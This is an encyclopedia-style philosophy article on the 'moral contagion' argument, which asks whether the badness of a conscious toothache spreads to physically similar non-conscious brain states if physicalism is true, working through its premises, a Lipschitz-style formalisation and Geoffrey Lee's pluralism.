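# The argument from moral contagion: does moral value spread from conscious states to physically similar non-conscious ones?

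## Conscious experience, brain states and moral value

The argument from moral contagion, in ethics and the philosophy of mind, is about which states of a brain, or of anything like a brain, matter morally. Most philosophers think that some conscious experiences matter, especially pain. Many also think that experiences are physical states. According to the argument, these two views together imply that moral significance spreads beyond consciousness, to non-conscious states that are physically very similar to conscious ones.

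### A toothache and its owner

When someone has an intense toothache, a molar has decayed, a nerve is inflamed, a signal travels to the brain, they hold their jaw, and the tooth hurts. The hurting is an instance of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to have the toothache. The moral contagion argument concerns this kind of consciousness. Shepherd and Levy, in *Consciousness and Morality*, distinguish it from what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, the availability of information for thinking, planning and controlling action. An ordinary toothache involves both, since it hurts and the person also knows about it, complains about it and calls a dentist.

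The word "conscious" applies both to mental states and to the beings that have them. As Chalmers explains in *Sentience and Moral Status*, there is something it is like to have a conscious mental state, and likewise something it is like to be a conscious being. So the toothache is a conscious state, and the patient who has it is a conscious being. In dreamless sleep the patient is in no conscious state, but she keeps the capacity for such states, and Andrew Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) counts anything with that capacity as a conscious subject.

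Moral vocabulary also distinguishes states from beings. A state has intrinsic value if it is good or bad for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. The toothache may be useful because it sends the patient to the dentist before an abscess forms, but it is still intrinsically bad. Moral status belongs to beings, and a being has it if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake, which a cup does not. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anybody else. Chalmers adds that status can be full, as with ordinary humans, or partial, as most people suppose it is with dogs.

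Whether a state has value and whether a being has moral status are separate questions. Shepherd and Levy connect them by suggesting that if a subject can enter into states that are good or bad in themselves, it merits treatment that takes account of this. They rightly call this inference plausible. Andrew Lee's position shows that the two questions can have different answers. He holds that consciousness is what makes an entity the kind of thing that can fare well or badly, but doubts that consciousness is itself one of the things that make a life go better. The moral contagion argument starts from the value of states, so anything it implies about the status of beings depends on the further inference from value to status.

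### Why the hurting seems to matter

In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung calls the claim that consciousness matters morally the orthodox view. On his reading of the literature, almost all ethicists accept at least a modest form of it, and most of the dissent comes from philosophers of mind.

Part of the support for the orthodox view comes from introspection. A raging toothache seems bad because of how it feels, and somebody who has one does not seem to need a moral theory to find out that it is bad. The philosopher Guy Kahane, whose argument Shepherd and Levy set out, asks whether you could be in exactly the total experiential state you are in when you suffer excruciating pain, and yet the state be not bad at all, or even a delight. Kahane finds that we can make no sense of this. It follows that the badness of suffering cannot vary while the experience stays the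 same. It does not strictly follow that suffering is bad *because* of how it feels, but Kahane takes that to be the best explanation available. Masochists are an awkward case for the view, as are patients with pain asymbolia, a neurological condition in which people recognise pain but do not mind it. Dung replies that the orthodox view requires only that some experiences matter because of how they feel, such as the toothache of somebody who minds it very much.

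Surgical practice also suggests that conscious experience matters morally. A surgeon makes the same cuts and leaves the same wound whether or not the patient is awake, and we anaesthetise people mainly so that they will not feel it. This evidence is imperfect, because a general anaesthetic also stops the patient from thinking, planning, objecting or noticing anything. Philosophers therefore prefer to imagine pairs of cases that differ only in whether they contain conscious experience. Dung observes that conscious agony is very bad, while unconscious processing that produces the same reflexive flinching is not nearly as bad. If the two cases differ in nothing else, the difference in value must be due to consciousness. This inference depends on the cases really being alike in every other respect, and on whether we can keep that stipulation in mind while consulting our intuitions.

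Patients in a persistent vegetative state are awake but give no outward sign of responding to anything, and courts have sometimes allowed doctors to withdraw their feeding tubes. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked such patients to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of their homes, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One patient's scans were indistinguishable from those of healthy volunteers. In 2010 the same team reported that another patient had used the method to answer yes-or-no questions. According to Shepherd and Levy, very many people took the scans as evidence that these patients were conscious, and therefore that they had a higher moral status than anyone had thought.

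It is less clear what the reaction proves, and the two disagree about it. Levy thinks access consciousness is what matters morally in these cases. On this view, a being with a serious interest in going on living must be able to form plans and care how its life goes, which requires information it can use in thought. The felt quality of its states contributes little. This is a real objection to basing all moral value on phenomenal consciousness. It is much weaker against the toothache example, since Levy allows that phenomenal consciousness may ground an interest in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones.

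If the toothache matters because of how it feels, then consciousness of some kind is *sufficient* for moral significance. It is a separate claim that consciousness is *required*, so that nothing without experience matters for its own sake. Strong sentientism, as Dung calls it, combines the two claims and holds that only consciousness matters. He defends only weak sentientism, which allows other properties to matter too. Chalmers is sympathetic to the second claim but does not think it is obvious. He leaves room for the idea that trees, and even zombies (creatures like us that lack experience), have partial moral status. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be autonomous agents who merit respect although nothing is good or bad for them. If he is right, moral standing does not require welfare, which would weaken one reason for thinking that it requires consciousness.

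Philosophers also disagree about which experiences matter morally. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, distinguishes three positions: moral significance requires experiences that feel good or bad, it requires only experience of some sort, or it requires no experience at all. Chalmers tests the first position by imagining "Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and pursue projects but feel neither pleasure nor pain. He judges that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. On the other side, Shepherd cites Andrew Lee's case of a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness. Shepherd and Lee both judge that such a creature adds nothing of value to an otherwise empty world. Whichever side one takes on these cases, one can still agree that an intense toothache is bad.

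### What the toothache might be

The other view behind the argument is reductive physicalism, which holds that each kind of experience is identical to, or fully definable as, a physical or functional kind. Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, gives the general form of such a claim as "to be F is to be G", where G is stated in physically acceptable terms. He illustrates the view with an analogy from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a grid of light and dark pixels makes up a face. The face is really there, but nothing needs to be added to the pattern of light and dark pixels to get it. Reductive physicalists think the whole world is like this, including experiences such as toothaches.

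They need not think that anyone could discover the definition by reflecting on toothaches. Geoffrey Lee (2012) says explicitly in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* that reflection may not reveal it, even to someone who knows all the physical facts.

On the neural version, the toothache is a certain pattern of firing among nerve cells. U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart put forward this view in the 1950s. They held that experiences are brain processes, in the way that lightning is an electric discharge. "Lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning, and it took experiments to discover that they refer to the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* distinguishes this view from the weaker claim that experiences merely accompany brain processes. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), Smart wanted to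 avoid the conclusion that "I am in pain" reports "an irreducibly psychical something". He held that a report of toothache is a true report of a process, which is in fact a brain process.

On the functional version, a state is a toothache because of the role it plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and (unless some stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. The account doesn't mention nerve cells. A more scientific candidate for the role is global broadcasting, in which the brain makes information available to many of its systems at once. On that theory, the toothache is the broadcasting of a damage signal from the molar to the systems for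 attention, memory, speech and planning all at once.

The two versions disagree about creatures unlike us. A Martian built of silicon could have a toothache if a toothache is a broadcast damage signal, but not if it is a pattern of neural firing, however the Martian behaves. In humans, as Dung notes, the functional process and the neural process that carries it out always occur together, so we cannot determine which of the two a toothache is by studying human brains alone.

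Both versions claim identity, and if two names pick out one thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. Smart accepted the consequence that if a sensation is identical to a brain process, and the brain process is between my ears, then the sensation is between my ears. It doesn't matter that the sensation doesn't feel as if it were there, because we can know a fact about something under one name and not under another. If the professor of anatomy is also the dean of the medical school, and the professor hiccups in lectures, then so does the dean, even if a visitor knows this only about the professor. In the same way, if a toothache is a pattern of firing that lasts forty minutes, the toothache lasts forty minutes. If that pattern closely resembles another pattern in the brain, so does the toothache, whether or not the person who has it could ever tell.

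The example has a limit, because being a professor and being a dean are different posts, even when one man holds both. A reductive physicalist makes a stronger claim about pain, that having the toothache and having the firing pattern (or the broadcast) are one property with two names. Among those who reject this claim, property dualists hold that the experience has a further, non-physical property, which is a basic ingredient of the world. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is present in simple form in the basic parts of matter, and many hope to explain human consciousness as a combination of these simple forms (Roelofs 2020).

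### A map of brain states

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, not because of its relations to other things. A brain's pattern of firing is intrinsic to that brain, whereas whether a toothache is the worst in the street depends on other people's toothaches. A damage signal's broadcast to twenty other systems is a relation between the signal and those systems, so it is not intrinsic to the signal. But the signal and the systems are all inside one brain, so the whole arrangement is intrinsic to that brain.

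We can compare brain states by plotting them on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how fast a certain group of nerve cells is firing, in spikes per second, and the vertical axis shows how many brain systems receive the damage signal. In an example with invented numbers, the toothache is at (60, 20). Another possible state of the same brain, at (59, 20), is barely different from it. If the molar were just as rotten but its owner were under a general anaesthetic, the brain might be in a state far from both, perhaps at (10, 1).

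This is a two-dimensional state space. A state space is the set of a system's possible states, arranged so that similar states lie close together. A real brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, so its state space would need a vast number of axes. No one could draw it, but each brain state would still be a point with near neighbours.

How near two states are depends on how one draws the map. The state at 59 across and 20 up differs from the toothache by one spike per second, and the state at 60 across and 19 up differs from it by one receiving system. If one spike per second counts for as much as one receiving system, both states are equally close to the toothache. If a receiving system counts for ten spikes, the second state is ten times as far away as the first. The choice of axes matters too, because someone who identifies the toothache with neural firing will care about horizontal distance,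 while someone who identifies it with broadcasting will care about vertical distance. On any version of the map, though, some points stand for conscious states and others for non-conscious ones. The line between them is either sharp or, if "conscious" is a vague word like "bald", blurred.

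## How the argument runs, step by step

If experiences are physical states, then wherever we draw the line between conscious and non-conscious states, some non-conscious states will be physically very similar to conscious ones. The moral contagion argument combines this with the claims that a toothache is bad and that it is identical to a brain state, then adds one principle about value. Let P be whatever physical or functional state the toothache turns out to be.

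1. An intense toothache is bad in itself.
2. The toothache is identical to P.
3. Some non-conscious states differ only slightly from P in their intrinsic nature.
4. A small difference in intrinsic nature makes at most a small difference in intrinsic value.
5. Therefore, some non-conscious states are nearly as bad as an intense toothache.

P is bad in itself because P is the toothache. Another state, Q, differs only slightly from P but is not conscious. If a slight difference in nature can make only a slight difference in value, then Q is nearly as bad as P. Someone in Q might still hold their jaw and groan, but they would feel no toothache.

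The argument would fail if the toothache were not identical to P. Someone could then grant that P and Q are nearly alike but say that the toothache is something further, something terrible that accompanies only P. If the toothache *is* P, Q can lack only whatever small thing separates it from P.

No step of the argument depends on anything specific to pain, so a parallel argument that starts from an intense pleasure leads to non-conscious states that are nearly as good as that pleasure.

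### The toothache, the identity and the neighbours

Introspection, our reasons for using anaesthetics and imagined pairs of cases all support the first premise. Anyone who goes further and thinks that only consciousness matters has to reject the conclusion, and therefore one of the premises.

Brian Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, compares conscious beings with tables. If you ignore a small chunk in one corner of a table, what remains has nearly everything it takes to be a table, and there are countless such remainders wherever there is one table. This is harmless, because nothing is better or worse off for being a table. But agony is bad, so we have reason to ask about its near neighbours, the states that have nearly everything it takes to be agony.

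Pautz rejects the reductive view, which identifies experiences with physical states, but he explains clearly why people hold it. If experiences were something over and above physical states, we would need special laws linking each kind of brain state to its experience, and those laws would make our theory of the world more complicated. Identities require no such laws. Once we know that lightning is an electric discharge, we need no further law to explain why the two always occur together. Pautz adds that just after the big bang, every property was presumably either physical or built up from physical ones. If so, it is hard to say when properties of some other kind began to appear.

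Many philosophers find these considerations persuasive. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 55 per cent of philosophers of mind favoured physicalism and about 28 per cent favoured a non-physicalist view. The 55 per cent figure overstates support for the second premise, because some physicalists think that physical states fix which experiences we have but are not identical to those experiences. Pautz also describes his own view as compatible with a form of materialism.

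States that differ slightly from P are easy to find. Cutter describes a brain with one neuron left out, and a pain with the movement of one particle left out. It is harder to find a similar state that is *not conscious*, because a toothache minus the movement of one particle is presumably still a toothache. Cutter argues that a physicalist should think so.

There is a general reason to expect such neighbours somewhere. Suppose a series of brain states leads from the toothache to deep anaesthesia, each only slightly different from the one before. The series starts with a conscious state and ends with a non-conscious one. If the line between conscious and non-conscious states is sharp, some conscious state in the series is directly followed by a non-conscious one that differs from it only slightly.

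But an intense toothache may dull gradually as an anaesthetic takes hold, leaving only a faint ache that hardly matters as the conscious member of that pair. Its non-conscious neighbour would then, unsurprisingly, hardly matter either. If value always fades like this before the boundary, the third premise is false of intense pains. The argument therefore requires a series in which the pain is still bad when consciousness stops.

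The two-dimensional map suggests what such a series might look like. Suppose a damage signal is conscious when at least fifteen brain systems receive it (this threshold, like the map, is invented). We start at the toothache, at (60, 20), keep the nerve cells firing at 60 spikes per second, and cut off the receiving systems one at a time. The state at (60, 15) is conscious and the state at (60, 14) is not, although the signal is equally strong in both. If the strength of the signal is what makes the pain intense, the last conscious state in this series is still an intense pain.

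Whether real brains allow this is partly a question for neuroscience. It depends on what makes a pain intense, what makes it conscious, and whether one can change without the other. If both depend on the same thing, the intensity will disappear along with consciousness.

Those who discuss the argument mostly assume that some non-conscious states are physically very similar to bad experiences. Bradley and Saad say that if consciousness is a neural state, it is similar to many neural states that are not conscious. Dung, setting out an argument by the philosophers Peter Carruthers and François Kammerer, says that various animals have mechanisms that resemble human global broadcasting to different degrees and in different respects. If a toothache is a broadcast damage signal, a rabbit with a sore tooth may be in a somewhat similar state, and there may be creatures whose states are close to a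 toothache but don't count as one.

### Why small differences should matter little

The small-differences principle, the least familiar of the premises, combines two claims. The first is that two states can differ in intrinsic value only if they differ in some natural respect, meaning one that can be described without words such as "good" and "bad". The second is that the natural difference limits how large the difference in value can be.

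The first thought is not quite trivial, because what we value for its own sake can apparently depend on where a thing came from, not only on what it is like in itself. A woman may treasure her dead mother's wedding ring for its own sake and care nothing for an exact copy. Such dependence seems much less plausible for pain. If two people are in states that are exactly alike in themselves, it is hard to believe that a difference in their surroundings could put one in agony and leave the other perfectly all right.

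Cutter defends this judgement against a proposal by the philosopher Ted Sider, who compares being conscious with being a house. All of a house except one window would be a house if it stood alone, but we do not count it as a second house, because it is part of a bigger one. Sider suggests that, in the same way, your brain minus one neuron has everything inside it that a conscious being needs, and fails to be conscious only because it is part of something larger that also has what is needed. Cutter replies that being part of something larger could not make such a difference to how bad things are. In Cutter's view, if a thing is exactly like somebody in excruciating pain, its condition is just as bad, and it is "cold comfort" that the word "conscious" does not apply to it.

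In the limiting case of moral contagion, the conscious and non-conscious things do not differ intrinsically at all. Sider's proposal allows for such pairs, and Cutter judges that both things would be equally badly off. One can find this judgement plausible without accepting the proposal. The case shows how odd it would be for the badness of pain to depend only on whether something is labelled conscious.

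*It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* contains a related argument about computers. Alice and Bob are both physicalists who agree on what a certain computer is made of and how it works, but Alice thinks it is conscious and Bob thinks it is not. Since neither believes in any further, non-physical facts about the computer, according to the paper they disagree only about which physical property our concept of consciousness refers to. One of them may well be right. But a thing with moral standing matters for its own sake, and whether it does cannot depend on what people's concepts refer to.

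The same reasoning applies to P and Q. If it is right, P cannot be terrible and Q harmless merely because P falls under the concept of consciousness and Q does not. The physical difference between them, which is small, has to explain the moral difference. A defender of the boundary can reply that our concept picks out a physical difference that matters in its own right. That position is consistent, but she then needs to explain why such a small physical difference matters so much.

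None of this yet limits the size of the difference in value. The best starting point for that is Geoffrey Lee's observation about zombies. Suppose that a zombie has a state that does what pain does in us, so that injury causes it and it makes the zombie wince, but there is nothing it is like to be in it. We think the zombie's "pain" is not bad in the way ours is, and Lee's explanation is that we take it to be nothing like real pain. The big difference between the two states seems to be a natural one that underlies the moral difference, rather than the moral difference itself. Lee grants that somebody could deny this, but he thinks doing so would depart from the way we normally think.

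The small-differences principle is the contrapositive of this thought. If a big difference in value requires a big natural difference, then where the natural difference is small, the difference in value is small too.

Lee's observation also helps explain why the conclusion sounds absurd at first. When we imagine a state that resembles pain in every way except that it isn't conscious, we imagine darkness, which seems nothing like agony. A property dualist can say that this impression is correct, since the zombie lacks a fundamental property. A reductive physicalist cannot say this about Q, because on her account Q lacks nothing except, perhaps, a few spikes per second or one receiving system. She may still believe that Q is harmless, but she cannot support this by saying that Q is nothing like pain.

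The observation concerns what we ordinarily think, and it comes from a single pair of cases in which both differences seem large. It fits the claim that a big difference in value always requires a big natural difference, but it fits equally well with the weaker claim that a difference in value requires a natural difference of the right *kind*, whatever its size. Lee does not decide between these claims in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, where he sets moral significance aside to ask whether consciousness marks a deep division in nature. So the small-differences principle has some support, but it is the premise that a reductive physicalist has most reason to question.

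### Where the argument comes from

The argument is recent. Lee's paper circulated as a draft in 2012. In 2017, *Philosophical Perspectives* published Cutter's *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness* in the same volume as a paper on a related subject, Pautz's argument that consciousness is irreducible. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, credits Cutter's paper, along with later work by Geoffrey Lee and Jonathan Birch, with arguing that certain kinds of physicalism conflict with the special moral importance of the line between consciousness and its absence.

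The agenda mentions Pautz only for comparison, which seems right. He too starts from the fact that many physical candidates for consciousness differ only insignificantly, but he is concerned with how consciousness lets us know and think about things, not with its moral value. Dung groups Cutter's 2017 paper separately, with arguments that it may be indeterminate whether a being is conscious. He adds that some authors in that group do not believe in the indeterminacy and use it to discredit an assumption that leads to it.

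Bradley and Saad give the shortest version of the argument. They write that physicalism arguably reduces the moral significance of consciousness by suggesting that consciousness is "descriptively and hence morally similar to many non-conscious properties". The small-differences principle justifies the step from descriptive to moral similarity. Bradley and Saad are concerned with the moral status of beings, and they apply the point to an imagined near-future AI system, which might have an unconscious physical state similar enough to consciousness to give it moral interests.

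François Kammerer argues for nearly the same conclusion. He says that if materialism is true, conscious states are unlikely to have a role in grounding value that their nearest non-conscious counterparts do not share. But he also assumes that introspection misrepresents our experiences, and the moral contagion argument does not need that assumption. The discussion continues in *The Importance of Being Conscious* (2026), an Oxford University Press collection with chapters by Lee, Cutter, Pautz, David Papineau and Jonathan Simon. Lee's chapter is partly about what he now calls "pseudo-consciousness".

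The reasoning comes from these philosophers, but the label "moral contagion" may not. In psychology, the phrase instead means the feeling that a person's goodness or wickedness passes to the things they touch, which makes many people reluctant to wear a murderer's sweater.

The label "contagion" can also mislead, because nothing passes from P to Q. Q might occur in a different brain or a different century from P, and it would be exactly as bad if nobody had ever had a toothache. If Q is bad, it is bad because of its own intrinsic nature, and its resemblance to P is our reason for thinking so.

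### One step across the boundary, or many

The argument has two forms, which are easy to confuse. In the one-step form, we infer that a non-conscious state is bad because it is physically similar to a bad conscious state. In the chain form, we repeat the inference from each state to another similar one, going from a toothache through the state of an anaesthetised brain to the state of a thermostat or a pebble. If the badness carries over at every step, then the pebble's state is bad too.

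A little mathematics shows that the small-differences principle supports the one-step form but not this version of the chain. Let V(x) be the intrinsic value of a state x, with negative numbers for bad states, and let d(x, y) be the distance between states x and y on the map. We can then write the principle as

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

The left-hand side is the size of the difference in value, regardless of which state is worse. L is a fixed number, the most that value can change over one unit of distance. Mathematicians call the inequality a Lipschitz condition.

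Suppose that the toothache has a value of −100. A state at distance d from it must then have a value between −100 − L·d and −100 + L·d. Only the upper limit matters here. With L = 10, a state at distance 2 has a value of −80 or worse, and a state at distance 5 has a value of −50 or worse. At distance 10 the upper limit reaches 0, so a state there may be neutral.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has a unit for the badness of a toothache or an agreed way to measure the distance between two brain states. The table shows how the upper limit changes with L for the same toothache.

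| Distance from the toothache | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | −98 or worse | −90 or worse | −50 or worse |
| 2 | −96 or worse | −80 or worse | no badness guaranteed |
| 5 | −90 or worse | −50 or worse | no badness guaranteed |
| 10 | −80 or worse | no badness guaranteed | no badness guaranteed |

So the guaranteed badness weakens with distance and reaches zero at a distance of 100/L. Milder pains have smaller neighbourhoods. With L = 10, a pain of value −20 guarantees badness only within a distance of 2. But every intense pain has a neighbourhood of its own, whether it occurs in a person, a dog or an octopus, so a non-conscious state that is nothing like my toothache may still be very close to somebody else's agony.

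We can measure the distance between two states by adding the difference in spikes per second to the difference in the number of receiving systems. The state at (59, 19) is then 2 units from the toothache at (60, 20), and the state at (55, 15) is 10 units from it. If a signal must reach fifteen receiving systems to be conscious, the nearest non-conscious state is at (60, 14), 6 units away, so its value is −40 or worse, which is bad but hardly "nearly as bad" as the toothache. If the signal must reach all twenty systems, the nearest non-conscious state is only 1 unit away, and its value is −90 or worse. If it must reach only eleven, the nearest is 10 units away and may be neutral.

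The result also depends on the starting point. If we had independent grounds for thinking that the pain at (60, 15) is just as bad as the original toothache, we could measure from there instead, and the state at (60, 14) would have a value of −90 or worse. The argument is therefore strongest when an intense pain lies right beside the boundary, so it matters whether pains become less intense as they approach it.

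L cannot be arbitrarily small. On this map, the brain under a general anaesthetic is at (10, 1), which is 50 + 19 = 69 units from the toothache. If that state is neutral, value changes by 100 over those 69 units, so L must be at least about 1.45. Any pair of states whose values we are sure of also sets a minimum for L.

Finding a maximum is much harder. With a finite number of states, a large enough L always satisfies the condition, but the condition then no longer supports the conclusion. The small-differences principle therefore supports the conclusion only if L is modest compared with the distance to the nearest non-conscious state. L also has meaning only relative to a particular map, since halving the unit of distance doubles every distance, and L then has to halve.

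This makes the chain form look much weaker. In a chain of n steps, each of length s, no single step can change the value by more than L·s, but the changes can add up to n·L·s. With L = 10 and steps of length 0.1, each step changes the value by at most 1, but a hundred steps may change it by 100, and the chain may by then have reached a neutral state. The principle supports the chain for some way past the boundary of consciousness, but its guarantee weakens with every step and does not extend to pebbles.

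To reach that conclusion we would need a different premise, that *no step makes any difference*. The toothache is −100, so its neighbour is −100, and so on to the end of the chain. This is a sorites, an ancient kind of puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so that even a single grain would be a heap. The premise is false, because if the toothache is −100 and the pebble is 0, the changes along the way have to add up to 100. In a chain of a hundred steps, at least one must make a difference of 1 or more.

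Another premise seems milder but has the same defect. It is that if a state is bad at all, any state that differs only slightly from it is also bad to some degree. Applied repeatedly along the chain, this again implies that pebbles are in a bad state, if only by a tiny amount. The small-differences principle does not imply this premise. With L = 10 and steps of 0.1, a state with a value of −0.5 can have a neutral neighbour. The objection that the argument would make pebbles matter therefore refutes both of these sorites premises but does not affect the one-step form.

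The claim that value does not jump is too weak to support the argument. It means that value is continuous: for every margin ε, however small, there is some distance δ such that all states within δ of the toothache have values within ε of −100. This is a weaker condition than a limit on steepness, because δ can be arbitrarily small. Suppose that value rises smoothly from −100 to 0 within a distance of 0.001 from the toothache. If the nearest non-conscious state is at a distance of 0.002, that state may be entirely neutral.

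Continuity would be enough if the toothache lay exactly on the boundary, with non-conscious states arbitrarily close to it, because some of those states would then have to be nearly as bad. But where states come in whole steps, continuity doesn't limit how much value can change from one to the next. On our simple map, a brain system either receives the damage signal or does not, so no state has nineteen and a half receiving systems. If the firing rate is fixed, no other state lies within half a unit of the toothache. The value could then go from −100 to 0 when a single system drops out and still count as continuous. So the argument requires a limit on how steeply value can change.

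### What one can give up

Someone who finds the conclusion incredible could deny that the toothache is bad or that it has close non-conscious neighbours. Hardly anyone wants to deny that it is bad, and whether it has such neighbours depends on how consciousness and pain fade out. If we accept both premises, there are three options.

One can accept the conclusion that some non-conscious states are nearly as bad as a toothache. This fits Lee's suggestion that consciousness belongs to a family of properties of roughly equal importance, and it does not require moral concern for objects such as pebbles.

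One can deny that the toothache is identical to P. If the toothache is something over and above P, then we can't infer how similar it is to a painless state from how physically similar P is to Q. Those who take this option treat the moral importance of consciousness as evidence about what consciousness is.

One can instead keep the identity and deny the small-differences principle. Value can still change gradually almost everywhere, so that a slightly duller toothache is slightly less bad, but it must change sharply at the boundary. If P has a value of −100 and Q, one unit away, is neutral, then value changes by 100 over that single unit, ten times as much as a limit of L = 10 would allow.

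## The view that non-conscious states matter too

The most direct response to the moral contagion argument is to accept its conclusion. On the invented map, this means cutting one more brain system off from a damage signal could end a toothache without ending much of what was bad about it. Almost everyone finds this hard to believe at first. The best case for believing something like it comes from Geoffrey Lee, who thinks reductive physicalists have overestimated how special consciousness can be on their own view. Lee's paper, later published in *Blockheads!*, an MIT Press volume on the philosophy of Ned Block, mostly concerns kinds of importance other than moral importance, so applying it to pain takes extra steps.

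### A family of similar properties

Lee distinguishes three ways in which consciousness seems important. It seems descriptively important, because an account of the universe without it would omit a major division in nature. It seems epistemically important, because consciously seeing a cup appears to justify beliefs about the cup in a way that unconscious processing does not. And it seems morally important, as the toothache example shows. We also tend to think that nothing else is nearly as important in any of these respects.

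Lee, who calls his view deflationary pluralism, rejects only this last idea. Pluralists can agree that consciousness is real, causes things and matters. But they hold that it is one of a family of properties that matter about equally, and that a creature could have one of the others without being conscious.

Lee calls a state consciousness-like if it does roughly the job that consciousness does in humans. A creature with such a state is "pseudo-conscious", however important the state is, and "quasi-conscious" if the state is as important as consciousness. Ordinary conscious people are trivially quasi-conscious, so the controversial claim is that some non-conscious creatures are too. Because the definition requires equal importance, showing that a robot processes information as we do is not enough to show that it is quasi-conscious.

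Some properties in the family differ from consciousness only in where their boundaries lie. Suppose lobsters are barely conscious. Lee imagines a community whose word "conscious" works like ours except that it narrowly excludes lobsters. Its members also say it is wrong to boil "conscious" animals alive, but they boil lobsters. On the common-sense view, they have missed what matters about lobsters. A pluralist holds that the property they care about matters just as much as consciousness, so their practice is as reasonable as ours.

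The same reasoning works in the other direction. Suppose shrimps just fail to be conscious, and a third community draws the line slightly lower than we do and includes them. If the property this community cares about is as important as ours, then shrimps have something as important as consciousness, and it matters little that our word does not apply to them. Lee expects most physicalists to accept this version of pluralism on reflection, since it is hard to see how a property only very slightly different from consciousness could be much less important. This version is also the closest to the conclusion of the moral contagion argument.

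Another version concerns aliens. Suppose that human consciousness is a kind of synchronised firing, at forty cycles per second, that integrates information from different parts of the brain. An alien with no nerve cells might integrate information in a quite different way. It would then not be conscious, but it would have a state that does for its mental life what consciousness does for ours. Lee thinks that this state could be just as important. Even if consciousness stands out among human states, the alien's state may stand out just as much among alien ones.

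The small-differences principle does not by itself show that the alien's states matter. The alien has no nerve cells, so it has no place on a map whose axes measure neural firing, though it may be very close to the toothache on one whose axes measure functional organisation. Someone who wants to include the alien therefore needs a reason to think that a state's function matters more than what it is made of.

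One could also reply that the alien is conscious, because functioning in the right way is enough for consciousness. Lee answers with a human baby and Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek* that Block uses as an example. Data works like a human adult at the level of everyday psychology but is quite different inside, while a baby does not work like an adult even at that level. If both are conscious because of something they share, it must be something extremely abstract, which a bumblebee or a smartphone might have too. This raises the question of whether anything so abstract could matter very much. Lee finds it more attractive to say that the baby and Data resemble an adult in different respects, and that both have something as important as consciousness even if one of them is not conscious.

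### Judging importance from the inside or the outside

A physicalist who identifies the toothache with P can judge the importance of P in two ways. Working top down, she starts from her conviction that the toothache is terrible and concludes that P is terrible. Working bottom up, she starts by examining P, and if she finds nothing special about it, she concludes that the toothache matters less than she thought. Lee argues that reductive physicalism favours the bottom-up method.

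Lee argues that if a toothache is a complicated pattern of neural firing, the person who has it cannot discover this through introspection. The importance of a complex property depends on what the property is, and perhaps on its surroundings, so someone who knows what it is should be better able to judge its importance than someone who merely has it. Lee accepts the surprising consequence that a scientist who had never felt anything could know better than we do what consciousness is. If she compared our brains with the alien's, she would find two complicated arrangements doing similar jobs, and would seem to have little reason to treat ours as special.

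Lee works out this last step for descriptive importance, which for high-level properties he takes to be the power to explain things causally. The scientist could judge this from the physical facts. We can describe a brain at many levels of detail, and a more abstract description covers more creatures but gives less information about each. There seems to be no correct way to weigh breadth against detail, so we have no reason to expect the level at which we find consciousness to explain much more than the others. Lee admits that explanatory power is not quite what he has in mind when consciousness strikes him as important, because it might seem just as important if it caused nothing.

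John Hawthorne has objected to the bottom-up method with the example of truth. If truth is a complicated relation between sentences and the world, there must be a slightly different relation, truth\*, which some false sentences have. From the outside, the two relations look much alike. But if somebody tells you that your hair is on fire, you want to know whether it is true, not whether it is true\*. Hawthorne thinks this preference is reasonable, although only people who use the concept of truth can appreciate why. Lee replies that one would have to examine each such concept separately, and that it is hard to see how using a concept would give someone this insight.

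Lee also considers Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials* novels, in which a golden dust is the basis of consciousness and the heroine tries to stop it escaping from the world. It would be perverse of her to decide that consciousness cannot matter much because it is only dust. Lee doesn't think this supports the top-down method, because readers imagine the dust as *causing* consciousness, not as being identical to it. They are therefore imagining a world in which dualism is true, and their reaction does not help us decide what to say if physicalism is true.

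Physicalism's identity claim does not by itself favour the bottom-up method. If the toothache is P, then the toothache and P have the same value. We can infer that P is terrible because the toothache is terrible, or that the toothache is nothing special because P is nothing special. Both inferences are valid, so the choice depends on which starting point we have more reason to believe. Most people are much surer that an intense toothache is bad than of any judgement about the value of a firing pattern.

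The bottom-up method is a poor way of finding out how bad a toothache is, because moral importance also raises a problem that explanatory power does not. The unfeeling scientist could learn everything about what P does and explains without learning that P is bad. To judge whether it is bad, she needs moral principles. If she takes them from us, she relies partly on judgements about things like toothaches that we made from our own experience. If she does not, she may find no value in anything, and the method would then count against the importance of friendship and justice as much as that of pain.

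Studying states from the outside is much better for comparing a toothache, P, with a physically similar non-conscious state, Q. There is nothing it is like to be in Q, so a person with a toothache cannot introspect Q or tell by introspection how it differs from P. A physicalist can therefore judge the badness of the toothache from the inside and the difference between P and Q from the outside. The moral contagion argument requires only this combination, not a general policy of trusting the unfeeling scientist.

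A defender of the top-down method can object that we are also convinced, from the inside, that it makes an enormous difference whether anything is felt at all. This conviction counts against the small-differences principle. But nobody has experienced Q, so the conviction cannot come from comparing P with Q in experience. It probably comes from imagining what the absence of experience is like.

### Parfit on survival and on pain

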